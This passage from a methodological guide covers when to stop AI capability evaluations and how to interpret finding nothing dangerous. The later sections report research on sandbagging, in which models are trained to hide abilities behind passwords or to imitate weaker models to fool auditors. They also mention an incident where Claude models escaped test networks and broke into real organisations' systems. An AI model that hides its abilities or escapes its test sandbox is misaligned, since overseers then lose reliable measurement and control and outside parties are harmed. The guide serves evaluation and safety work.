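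Repeating each task only until the model first succeeds finds abilities with fewer runs, but it distorts the estimated success rate. If a model succeeds 20% of the time, dividing one success by the number of attempts it took gives 40% on average. Evaluators who also want the rate should measure it with a separate, fixed number of runs.

### Checking the results during the test

An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who checks after every batch and stops as soon as one configuration looks significantly better than another has a new chance of a false alarm at each check. The table shows how often false alarms occur when two configurations are equally good and the batches are the same size. The last column gives the number of standard errors to require at every check to keep the overall false-alarm rate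 at 5%.

| Number of checks | False alarms when requiring 1.96 standard errors | Standard errors needed for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |

According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), the false alarm rate approaches 100% if the test can go on indefinitely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which researchers checked the results after every 10 respondents, starting at 100 and ending at 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while a test designed for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%.

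Sequential tests account for repeated checks. Abraham Wald developed them during the Second World War to make industrial quality control cheaper. The stricter thresholds in the table come from a method that Stuart Pocock proposed for clinical trials in 1977. The evaluator has to set the maximum number of checks in advance. With five checks, each interval is 23% wider than an ordinary one.

Newer "anytime-valid" methods remove that last requirement. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose an evaluator will call for safeguards if a model's success rate is above 10%. The bettor starts with $1 and bets that it is. After each run, the bettor's money is multiplied by

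1 + λ(x − v),

where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, v is the hypothesised rate of 10%, and λ is the size of the bet. If λ is 2, a success multiplies the money by 2.8 and a failure by 0.8. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bettor expects no profit and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Four successes in nine runs bring the total to $20.14. The evaluator can then stop and conclude that the rate is above 10%, however many times they checked.

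*CELEUS* (2026) uses such bets to build intervals for language-model scores. For each possible score, one bettor wagers that the true score is higher and another that it is lower. The scores that neither bettor has ruled out form an interval that is valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

Stopping once an interval is narrow enough is less vulnerable to repeated checking than stopping once a difference is significant, because the interval's width depends mainly on the number of runs. With pass/fail results, the width also depends on the observed success rate, so a string of early failures can make the interval narrow too soon.

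### Tools that stop a test early

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an open-source tool that applies a precision rule while a test is running. It tracks a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, for each task and for each group of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark. The statistical model for a group lets tasks differ in difficulty but uses all their results to improve each task's estimate. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when it has almost stopped shrinking and further runs would add little precision.

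*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each had about 200 tasks with 10 repeats, and the target was a 97% interval no more than 5 points wide. The tests ran to the end while optstop recorded when it would have stopped them. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs, or 81% on average. The resulting scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. The reduction was largest for continuous scores, at 93% or more, because a score on a fine scale carries more information than a pass or fail.

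The savings from stopping early depend on how many runs the evaluator had planned. These tests used short public benchmarks and 2,000 runs each. An agent evaluation with 30 tasks and 5 repeats has only 150 runs, so stopping early can save far fewer.

The tool has a safeguard against stopping too early on weak models. When estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, since the weakest model scored about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated results with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, testing stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, testing continued to 910 runs and the estimate was 0.8%.

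However, that simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. At the default setting of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% might have been too high to trigger it. Evaluators looking for rare successes should therefore raise the setting. They can first replay optstop on results they already have to see what it would have missed.

In simulated pass/fail data, optstop's intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, when they should have done so 94% of the time. The intervals also describe the model's average over the tasks in the test and don't show how it would do on new ones. An evaluator can reasonably use optstop to decide when to stop running tests and an anytime-valid method to calculate the interval that goes in the report.

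*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. The full benchmark had 14,400 questions. Stopping when the interval narrowed to 2.5 points on either side avoided 80% of the questions on average. Stopping when extra questions barely narrowed the interval avoided 44%, and left the interval only 0.13 points wider on each side than running the full benchmark.

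They also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. For pairs more than 2 points apart, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions. It separated 76% of all pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. The comparison favours the sequential method because it could use all 14,400 questions when necessary, but it still shows the advantage of using more questions on close pairs than on easy ones. Most of the pairs it could not separate were less than 1.2 points apart, and an evaluator may not care which of two models that close is better.

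For those cases, Arviv and colleagues suggest setting an equivalence margin in advance. With a margin of 2 points, testing stops once the results show that the models differ by less than the margin. An evaluator choosing between two scaffolds could do the same and keep the cheaper one. Testing can also stop when the score is clearly above or below a threshold, as in the betting example, which often takes far fewer runs than measuring the score precisely.

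### Weighing the gain against the price

Precision rules treat every point of accuracy as equally useful, even for a configuration that has no chance of being chosen. A cost rule instead compares the cost of more testing with how much it is likely to improve the final choice. The Gittins index does this by giving each configuration a single number, the score an alternative would need to make further testing of that configuration no longer worthwhile.

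The simplest case is one in which a single test reveals a configuration's score v. If the test costs c, measured in the same units as the score, the index G is the solution of

average of max(v − G, 0) = c.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example that is easy to restate in terms of configurations. An evaluator has one configuration that is known to solve 10 tasks and two that are untested. Each test costs as much as one solved task is worth.

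| | Possible results | Expected gain over 10, less the cost | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 tasks (50% chance) or 0 | ½ × 4 − 1 = 1.0 | 12 |
| B | 18 tasks (20% chance) or 0 | ⅕ × 8 − 1 = 0.6 | 13 |

Both indices are above 10, so the evaluator should keep testing, starting with B because its index is higher. Starting with B is better even though A has the larger expected gain, because the evaluator can still test A if B fails. It gives an average result of 11.4 after costs, compared with 11.3 for starting with A. The evaluator stops when the best known score is at least as high as every remaining index.

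If a solved task were worth half as much, each test would cost as much as two solved tasks are worth. The indices would fall to 10 for A and 8 for B, and the evaluator should stop without testing either.

Real runs reveal a configuration's success rate gradually, so the calculation has to allow for stopping partway. Xie and colleagues do this in GittinsEval, the cost-aware bandit method that they compared with BanditEval and FormatSpread. Suppose a configuration has had n of a possible H batches of runs, its estimated score is s, and the best alternative is worth α. Write V for the value of the evaluator's position if they make the best decision at each step. After the last batch, they take the better of the two:

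V_H(s; α) = max(s, α).

Before that, they either take the alternative or pay c for another batch, which changes the estimate from s to some new value S:

V_n(s; α) = max(α, −c + average of V_{n+1}(S; α)).

The index is the smallest α at which taking the alternative is at least as good as running another batch. A computer finds it by working backwards from the last batch. A configuration has a higher index when its estimate is high or uncertain, or when its runs use few resources.

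For example, an evaluation has one batch left, which costs $100. A configuration has an estimated score of 40%, and the batch will probably change that estimate by a few points (a standard deviation of 5 points).

| Value of one extra point | Cost of the batch in points | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 42.5% |
| $200 | 0.5 | 44.5% |
| $2,000 | 0.05 | 49.7% |

If another configuration is known to score 46%, the evaluator should stop in the first two cases and run the batch in the third. The test results are the same in all three cases, and only the value of a better score differs.

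GittinsEval has a setting, also called λ, that fixes this value. When every run costs the same, λ = 10⁻⁴ means that one point of score is worth 100 runs, or $1,000 at $10 a run. This setting gave the near-zero regret described earlier, and the stopping rule usually ended the test at 1% to 10% of the cost of testing everything. With λ ten times higher, so that a point was worth $100, GittinsEval stopped sooner but often chose worse configurations early in the search. With λ ten times lower, it usually took longer to stop, and on some subjects it had not stopped by 10% of the full cost.

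Xie and colleagues chose 10⁻⁴ after trying all three values on the same benchmarks, so the rule may stop less efficiently in a new evaluation. Many of the configurations also used older models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, to answer short questions. The rule also requires a minimum number of runs, because it stops only after at least one configuration has attempted every task. With 64 configurations, that minimum is 1.6% of the runs needed to test every configuration on every task.

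### The value of finding a danger

A company choosing a customer-service prompt might value an extra point by the money it saves on complaints. In a dangerous-capability test, the importance of an extra point depends on the starting score. Going from 0% to 5% on a task such as breaking into a power company's network could change the decision to release a model, while going from 50% to 55% probably would not.

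It makes more sense to value the decision that the result would change. If q is the chance that the next batch reveals a danger that the evaluator would otherwise miss, and L is the harm that finding it would prevent, the batch is worth its price c when

qL > c.

Suppose a batch of 100 runs costs $1,000 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing such a danger. The batch is worth running if the discovery would prevent more than $10 million of harm. A serious attack on infrastructure could easily cost more than that, and a pandemic vastly more. With stakes this high, it is worth continuing under the rule even when q is tiny, and the evaluator will usually run out of money or time before reaching the stopping point. The evaluator should then report that the budget ended the search, because calling the search complete would imply that further testing was not worthwhile.

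The estimate of q is also weak. If no run has succeeded, it depends mostly on what the evaluator believed before testing. GittinsEval has the same weakness, since it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Scores from a configuration that fails almost every time and occasionally does something catastrophic fit that assumption badly.

The developer also has a conflict of interest. It pays for the tests and loses sales while they continue, but much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. Someone other than the developer should therefore help set L before testing begins. The evaluator can also calculate the stopping point for values of L ten times higher and lower, to show readers how much the decision to stop depended on L. Cost rules are easier to defend for choosing among configurations, where a mistake lowers the score by a few points.

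### Plateaus

An evaluator can also stop when a larger budget no longer improves the result. Wei and colleagues recommended this rule for the number of attempts and rounds of interaction. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for tokens by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. Below such a budget, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

This plateau differs from the one optstop detects. An interval can stop narrowing at 2.5 million tokens per run even though the score would still rise at 50 million. More runs at the smaller budget would measure the score more precisely, but it would still be too low.

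An evaluator who compares token budgets that are close together can easily mistake slow progress for a ceiling. If each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 points, as in AISI's illustration, going from 50 million to 55 million tokens adds only 0.7. The evaluator should therefore compare budgets that differ by at least a factor of two.

In a small test, the success rate can appear to level off when it is still rising. If the second half of each run's budget truly adds 5.4 percentage points to the success rate, there is a 33% chance that none of 20 runs succeeds in that half. With 100 runs, the chance is 0.4%. An evaluator with few tasks needs to run each one several times before concluding that the success rate has stopped rising.

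Some abilities appear only at large token budgets, after smaller ones have shown no improvement. AISI's corporate network took at least 30 million tokens to complete, so an evaluator who counted completions at 5, 10 and 20 million would have seen zero each time. Two doublings without a completion would have looked like good evidence that the agent had reached its limit. Counting the steps the agent completed would have given better warning that a larger budget might succeed, because that number could rise before any run finished.

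It also helps to know why runs failed. If most failed runs reached the token limit, a larger budget might help. If the agents gave up, repeated the same command or submitted wrong answers well before the limit, more tokens alone probably won't help, but a different prompt or scaffold might.

A plateau also applies only to the model and setup that produced it. In 2024, METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens. AISI reports that on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Evaluators should look for the plateau again with each new model, using the budget that was enough for the last one only as a starting point. Some plateaus are real, at least for a given setup, as AISI found on HealthBench.

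### Stopping rules and untested configurations

All three rules apply only to the configurations and tasks already in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a whole ARC-AGI-3 game after OpenAI changed two settings. Repeating the standard test before that change would only have measured the model's failure more precisely. A cost rule would not have justified more runs unless the better setup was already on the list of configurations to test.

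## Stopping after finding nothing dangerous

A search that finds nothing dangerous makes it less likely that the model has a dangerous ability, but does not rule it out. How much less likely depends on how the evaluator chose the configurations and how often the search would have succeeded if the model had the ability.

Software testers have the same problem. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company that sold a fuzzer for certifying medical devices. The certification rules did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so the person running the fuzzer decided, mostly from experience.

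### What random sampling can rule out

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 configurations at random, runs each once on a dangerous task and sees no success. If the average success rate across the space of configurations is p, the chance of 300 straight failures is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the average is below about 1%. For n runs without a success, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

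A low average success rate is not very reassuring, because a determined user needs only one configuration that works. If each configuration either always works or never does, about 150 of the 15,360 in the earlier example could work even if 300 runs all failed. The table shows how the limits tighten with more runs.

| Random runs, all failures | Cost at $10 a run | Limit on the average success rate | Configurations that could still always work |
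|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $3,000 | 1.0% | 151 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 0.3% | 44 |
| 3,000 | $30,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 0.03% | 2 |

The last column assumes that the evaluator never draws the same configuration twice. The evaluator would have to test 95% of the space, at a cost of about $146,000, to rule out even one such configuration with 95% confidence. If that configuration worked only 5% of the time, every configuration would need 59 runs, and the total cost would be about $9 million.

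The average can also hide a part of the space that the sample barely covered. The example has 64 possible sets of tools, so only about five of the 300 runs use any particular set. If all five fail, the evaluator can only conclude that the success rate for that set is below about 45%. If specialists think one set is especially dangerous, the evaluator should sample it separately and report a separate limit for it.

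These limits hold only if the grader detects every success. The 1% limit rises to 1.1% if the grader detects 90% of successes, and to 3.3% if it detects 30%. The limit does not cover any kind of success that the grader can never detect.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

A search for varied failures often ends with several mild ones, and the evaluator then wants to know whether a worse kind remains. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem, which ecologists later faced when counting species in a forest. The Good-Turing estimate, which Böhme applied to fuzzing, gives the chance that the next run shows a kind not seen before as

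U = f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. With 3 such kinds in 2,000 runs, the chance is 0.15%, so the evaluator should expect a new kind about every 670 runs.

This is because any of the 2,000 runs could have come last, and the last run would have shown something new only if its kind of failure appeared in no other run. That is true of 3 of the 2,000 runs. The evaluator learns almost nothing about what is left to find from kinds that appeared many times.

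A related formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen. If f₁ kinds have been seen exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, about f₁²/(2f₂) are still unseen. With 3 kinds seen once and 2 seen twice, that is 9/4, or about two more.

Böhme illustrates the method with a week of fuzzing on a program that opens images. Böhme counted the paths that inputs took through the code, because no input crashed the program and counting only crashes would have given an estimated risk of zero. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gave a 7 in a million chance that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was 0.8 in a million. An undiscovered crash would count as a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause one could be no higher than that.

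To apply the same formula to agents, an evaluator could have a judge sort transcripts by what the agent tried, including harmless attempts. The estimate depends on how finely the judge sorts. Splitting one common approach into ten variants could create several kinds seen only once and raise the estimate, while grouping unlike approaches together would lower it.

The estimate is also much less certain with thousands of runs than with millions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds whatever the frequencies of the different kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

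1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n).

With 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, the guaranteed limit on the error is 11 percentage points, about 76 times the estimate of 0.15%. Lowering the limit to 0.15 points would take about 11 million runs. A fuzzer can do that many in a few hours, but nobody can afford that many agent runs. The typical error is much smaller than the limit, so "about one in 670" is a reasonable estimate, but the true rate isn't guaranteed to be close to it.

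The formula also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a limit on the same probability that stays valid even if the evaluator decides when to stop based on the results. The betting methods do the same for success rates.

### How adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good-Turing estimation requires every run to come from the same process. An adaptive search changes the process whenever it starts building on a promising test. Suppose the first 1,900 runs of a search turn up nothing unusual. The search then finds a scenario in which the agent has to hide a mistake, and 100 variations on it reveal 3 new kinds of failure, each seen once. The pooled estimate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, but the rate in the latest 100 runs is 3%.

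Böhme's 2018 tests suggested that the estimate worked reasonably well even for an adaptive fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer saves better inputs to build on. When the estimate reaches an acceptable level, an engineer may therefore need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

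They proposed two corrections. A "reset" estimator uses only the discoveries made since the fuzzer last saved a new input, or since it saved one of the last few. A "mean local" estimator keeps a separate record for each saved input, estimates the chance that changing that input will reveal something new, and averages these chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. In an AI search, the saved inputs would be the parent prompts or scenarios.

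*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested both corrections in 24-hour runs on eight programs. The reset estimator was too low on every program, typically by a factor of about 2,600. The mean local estimator was typically about 70 times too high, partly because it assigns a high default chance of discovery to saved inputs that the fuzzer has not tried yet. The mean local estimator is still the better of the two, because its error wastes money rather than making a dangerous system look safe.

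Another source of error is that discoveries come in groups. One input that reaches a new part of a program may run 1,000 new pieces of code, and the usual method counts each as a separate discovery. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached something unique. With a non-adaptive fuzzer, this cut the median error to about a fifth. With an adaptive one, it reduced the mean local estimator's typical overestimate from a factor of 70 to 33. An evaluator can do the same by counting a transcript once even if it contains five new kinds of failure.

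Another approach estimates the rate of discovery within short stretches of the search, during which the process changes less. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues shuffle the inputs within each stretch before estimating the rate. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of the rate and the elapsed time to forecast later rates. On four of five programs, their forecasts had at most a tenth of the error of a standard method that ignored the adaptation.

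All of these corrections come from software fuzzing, where each campaign has millions of inputs. For someone evaluating an AI model with only a few thousand runs, it is easier to freeze the search at the end and draw a final batch of tests from it, without letting any result affect the next test. If 300 of these tests produce no failures, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the frozen search produces failures less than 1% of the time. This limit doesn't cover what the search would have found if it had continued to adapt.

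### Forecasting rare failures in a large deployment

A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may still misbehave when millions of people use it. The 3/n limit can't rule this out, because it only puts the failure rate below 0.3%, which could mean thousands of failures in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close a prompt comes to causing a failure.

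For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model's response shows the bad behaviour. This can be one in a million, far too small to notice in an ordinary test. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts:

1. Calculate p for every prompt in the test, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of prompts S that score at least as high.
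3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the size of the deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes. It implies that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and the method assumes that it will keep doing so:

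| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 780 |

Many small risks also add up. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

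Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 generations. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

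Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any responses. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and checked them for key information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

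The method makes two large assumptions: that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, and that users don't adapt to the model's responses. An attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal violates both. The test also has to be large enough to estimate the shape of the tail from its ten worst prompts. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their data.

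Cost limits the use of forecasting for agents. Measuring 1,000 configurations with 100 runs each would cost $1 million at $10 a run, and if almost every result were zero, there would be no line to fit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures each prompt's risk more efficiently, then uses 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that the same forecasting method predicts its tail more accurately. Both still rely on the assumption about where the prompts come from.

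Forecasting and adaptive search are therefore useful for different reasons. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, but miss common ones if it varies the wrong things or gets stuck. A forecast is more useful to a company worried about ordinary use by millions of people than to an evaluator worried about one persistent attacker.

### Testing the search on a hidden ability

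Another way to judge a search that found nothing is to try the same search on a model known to have the ability. Researchers can create one by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can use the password to prove that the ability is there, then test whether people who don't know the password can find the ability.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared search techniques on ordinary password-locked models and on a more resistant type that scrambled its internal processing when the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability in both types, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the resistant type. A search limited to prompts could therefore have succeeded on the first task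 and missed the same kind of hidden ability on the second.

AISI later led a harder test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). "Sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on almost everything, while Oak hid only its skill at solving hacking puzzles. A blue team that did not know which models were hiding something had 160 person-hours to investigate without training them, then another 80 with training allowed.

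| Technique | Cedar, which hid many abilities | Oak, which hid hacking |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Not found | Partly found (8-point gain) |
| Training on one correct answer to the same kind of task | Found in full | Found (gain of about 35 points), but only after the game |
| Training on one correct answer to a different kind of task | Mostly found | Not found |
| Training the model to stop refusing requests | Not found | Not found |

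The prompts included worked examples and 16 sets of instructions. Cedar gained less from them than some models that were hiding nothing, and reading its transcripts revealed nothing suspicious. At the end of the first stage, the blue team wrote that Cedar was the only model it would be confident deploying.

After training on a single solved question, Cedar did better than it did with the password. During the game, nobody had time to train Oak this way on the hacking puzzles. The blue team trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and concluded that Oak was probably harmless. An evaluator with limited time should therefore train the model on the dangerous task itself rather than on a similar one.

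Training can also teach a model something new. Oak gained about 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password. Most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after seeing one game, because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. For a dangerous-capability test, this matters only if the attacker could not do the same training, and anyone with the weights of an open model can do it.

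### What a planted ability shows about natural ones

If a search misses an ability that a model is known to have, finding nothing in another model is weak evidence that nothing is there. Finding the known ability is harder to interpret, because a password-locked model has learned a simple habit of doing badly, and one correct example may be enough to break it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model hiding an ability in pursuit of its own goals could be harder to unlock. Such a model could also be easier to catch, because it might have to reason about what to hide, and an evaluator could read that reasoning.

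Evaluators probably miss abilities mostly because of ordinary under-elicitation, not because a model is hiding them. A search that finds a password-locked ability may still miss one that needs a better scaffold or a missing tool. A more relevant test is to take a task that the model can do in one known configuration, remove that configuration from the starting list, and see whether the search finds it or another that works. Evaluators can also check the search method against past cases, such as the two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol finish its ARC-AGI-3 game. If the method would not have found those settings, then its finding nothing dangerous in the next model should not reassure anyone.

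The share of planted abilities that a search finds shows how much a negative result should change the evaluator's mind. Suppose that the evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the search finds such abilities 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%.

If it finds them only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 15%, hardly lower than before the search.

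A few planted abilities give only a rough estimate of that share. A search that found ten out of ten could still miss up to 26% of similar abilities, at 95% confidence. Taylor and colleagues had only four models with hidden abilities, counting an easier practice game, and give no such estimate.

### Settings that the search never varied

None of these methods can show the effect of changing a setting that stayed fixed. Böhme notes that the statistical claims about a fuzzer hold only for inputs it can generate. Similarly, 10,000 failed runs of 2.5 million tokens each put the average success rate at that budget below 0.03%, but they can't be used to estimate the same model's success rate at 50 million tokens. Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical results showed how much widening the options can matter even when the search method stays the same.

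The evaluator can list the settings that the search held fixed and ask whether an attacker could change each one. The list should include fine-tuning, internet access, expert help during the run, several models working together, and tools that do not exist yet. If an attacker could easily change a setting, the evaluator should either test it or restrict the claim to people who can't change it. Nobody can calculate a probability for the settings missing from the list.

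### Claims an evaluator can defend

Here are the main claims that an evaluator might make after finding nothing, starting with the easiest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| We did not find the ability with this effort | A record of the configurations, runs, token budgets and hours of work | A slightly better search would find it |
| Random configurations from this space succeed less than 1% of the time on average | 300 random runs without a success, and a reliable grader | Some configurations always work |
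| This testing process now shows a new kind of failure about once in 670 runs | Good-Turing counts from a process that did not change | The next new kind is catastrophic |
| The worst of a million ordinary requests would succeed about 1 time in 780 | A tail forecast from prompts like those in real use | An attacker writes a prompt unlike any in the test |
| Our search usually finds abilities like this, and it found none here | Blind tests on similar models known to have the ability | The natural ability differs from the planted ones |
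| An attacker with this budget and these tools is unlikely to succeed | A sensitive search with at least the attacker's budget, tools and skill | A better-funded attacker succeeds |
| The model does not have the ability | More than testing can provide | – |

After an adaptive search, the numerical claims in the second and third rows need a separate batch of runs from a fixed process. *CART* (2026) is a good example of careful wording. It presents a search that uses each test of a model to choose the next. It reports that this search found more failures than a fixed set of tests, but states that the results do not estimate failure rates in real deployment.

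The phrase "no evidence of the ability" is best avoided because it is equally true after ten runs and after 10,000, and many readers will take it to mean that the ability is absent. A longer statement, such as "We found no working exploit in 6,000 runs of up to 50 million tokens, without internet access or fine-tuning", lets readers compare the testing with what an attacker could do.

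## Combining a fixed suite and a search in one budget and report

Most evaluators need both a fixed suite, to compare a new model with earlier ones, and a search, to estimate what the new model can do when configured well, so they have to split their budget between the two.

Suppose a government institute has $100,000 to test how well a new model can break into computer networks, enough for 10,000 runs at $10 each. It gives every model the same 100 standard tasks. It also has 150 private tasks that it has never used, and it sets aside 75 for the search, 25 for development and 50 as held-out tasks. These numbers are invented, and another threat would call for a different split.

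| Stage | Runs | What the institute does | Decision | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | 2,000 | Runs the new model and its predecessor in two standard scaffolds, with 5 attempts at each standard task | Is the new model better in the same setup? | Finish all 2,000, whatever the early results |
| Screening | 1,500 | Tries 16 configurations, then 4 more, once on each search task | Which settings should the search vary? | Stop after 16 if no confounded interaction matters |
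| Test of the search | 1,000 | Runs 10 short searches for known abilities hidden in an older model | How much would finding nothing mean? | Finish all 10 |
| Search | 3,500 | Tests 30 evolved scaffolds and 30 independent ones | Which four become finalists? | Stop at 60 scaffolds, with no extension |
| Confirmation | 2,000 | Compares finalists on development tasks, then runs three configurations on held-out tasks | What score should the institute report? | One pass, with no changes afterwards |

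Half of the fixed-suite runs go to the old model, to check whether a change in the software or the grader has shifted the scores since last year. Five attempts per task are enough, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. With the spread of difficulty in the earlier example, ten attempts would reduce the standard error of a model's average only from 3.5 points to 3.2.

Screening covers six settings other than the token budget, which stays at 50 million because long runs also give the results for smaller budgets. Each average effect comes from comparing 600 runs with another 600, so its standard error is below 3 points. The institute decides in advance that the search will vary any setting that changes the score by at least 6 points, alone or in combination. The other settings stay at whichever level costs less. If fewer than 5% of the runs succeed, the institute will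 count completed steps instead of full successes.

The test of the search gets the smallest share of the budget because it doesn't measure the new model directly. The institute runs it before the main search so that it can still fix the method if the test fails. If the short searches find 7 of the 10 hidden abilities, the 95% range for the true share is 35% to 93%. An evaluator who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous would lower that to about 7% if the main search found nothing, or to between 2% and 14% across that range. A 100-run search is weaker than the full search, so the test probably understates what the full search can find.

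The search gets the largest share of the budget because changing the configuration can move a score as much as a year of new models. Half of its 3,500 runs go to evolution and half to independent sampling, which serves as the baseline and can also produce the winning scaffold. Each half uses 1,750 runs to test 30 scaffolds on 40 shared tasks, the best ten on the other 35 tasks, and the best five for 40 more runs each.

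Doubling the number of independent scaffolds to 60 would take another 1,750 runs. If the scaffolds' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, that would raise the expected true score of the best one by only about 1.4 points. The institute would have to give up most of the confirmation stage to free up those runs, and would then have no reliable score to report.

In the confirmation stage, the four finalists make five attempts at each development task, which takes 500 runs. The better scaffold from each half and the standard configuration then make ten attempts at each held-out task. The headline score comes from the finalist that did better on the development tasks, even if the other does better on the held-out tasks. The ten attempts also show what an attacker who can retry would achieve. The institute and the developer agree beforehand that a verified success at any stage on a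 task that specialists have marked as critical will lead to stronger safeguards.

Before the first run, the institute has to check that its test network is sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into three organisations' real systems.

### When expert grading is the scarce resource

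In a biology evaluation, generating an answer might cost $1 and having an expert grade it $50. With the same $100,000, the institute could buy 1,500 expert grades and still have $25,000 for generating answers and running a judge. It therefore plans in grades instead of runs:

| Use | Expert grades |
|---|---|
| Fixed suite: 3 answers to each of 50 questions from the new and old models | 300 |
| Pilot: 50 answers from each of 8 very different configurations | 400 |
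| Checks during the search: 5 batches of 20 answers | 100 |
| Held-out test: 5 answers to each of 40 questions from 3 configurations | 600 |
| Known good and bad answers, mixed in without the experts' knowledge | 100 |

The pilot replaces screening and determines whether the judge is good enough to guide a search. If it is, the finalists get expert-corrected scores. If not, the remaining grades go to a few configurations designed by specialists.

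Each batch of 20 has mostly answers the judge scored highly and a few it rejected. The search stops if the experts reject clearly more of the high-scoring answers than they did in the pilot. The known answers take the place that hidden abilities have in the cyber plan. If experts approve protocols with a planted fatal error, their other grades are less trustworthy.

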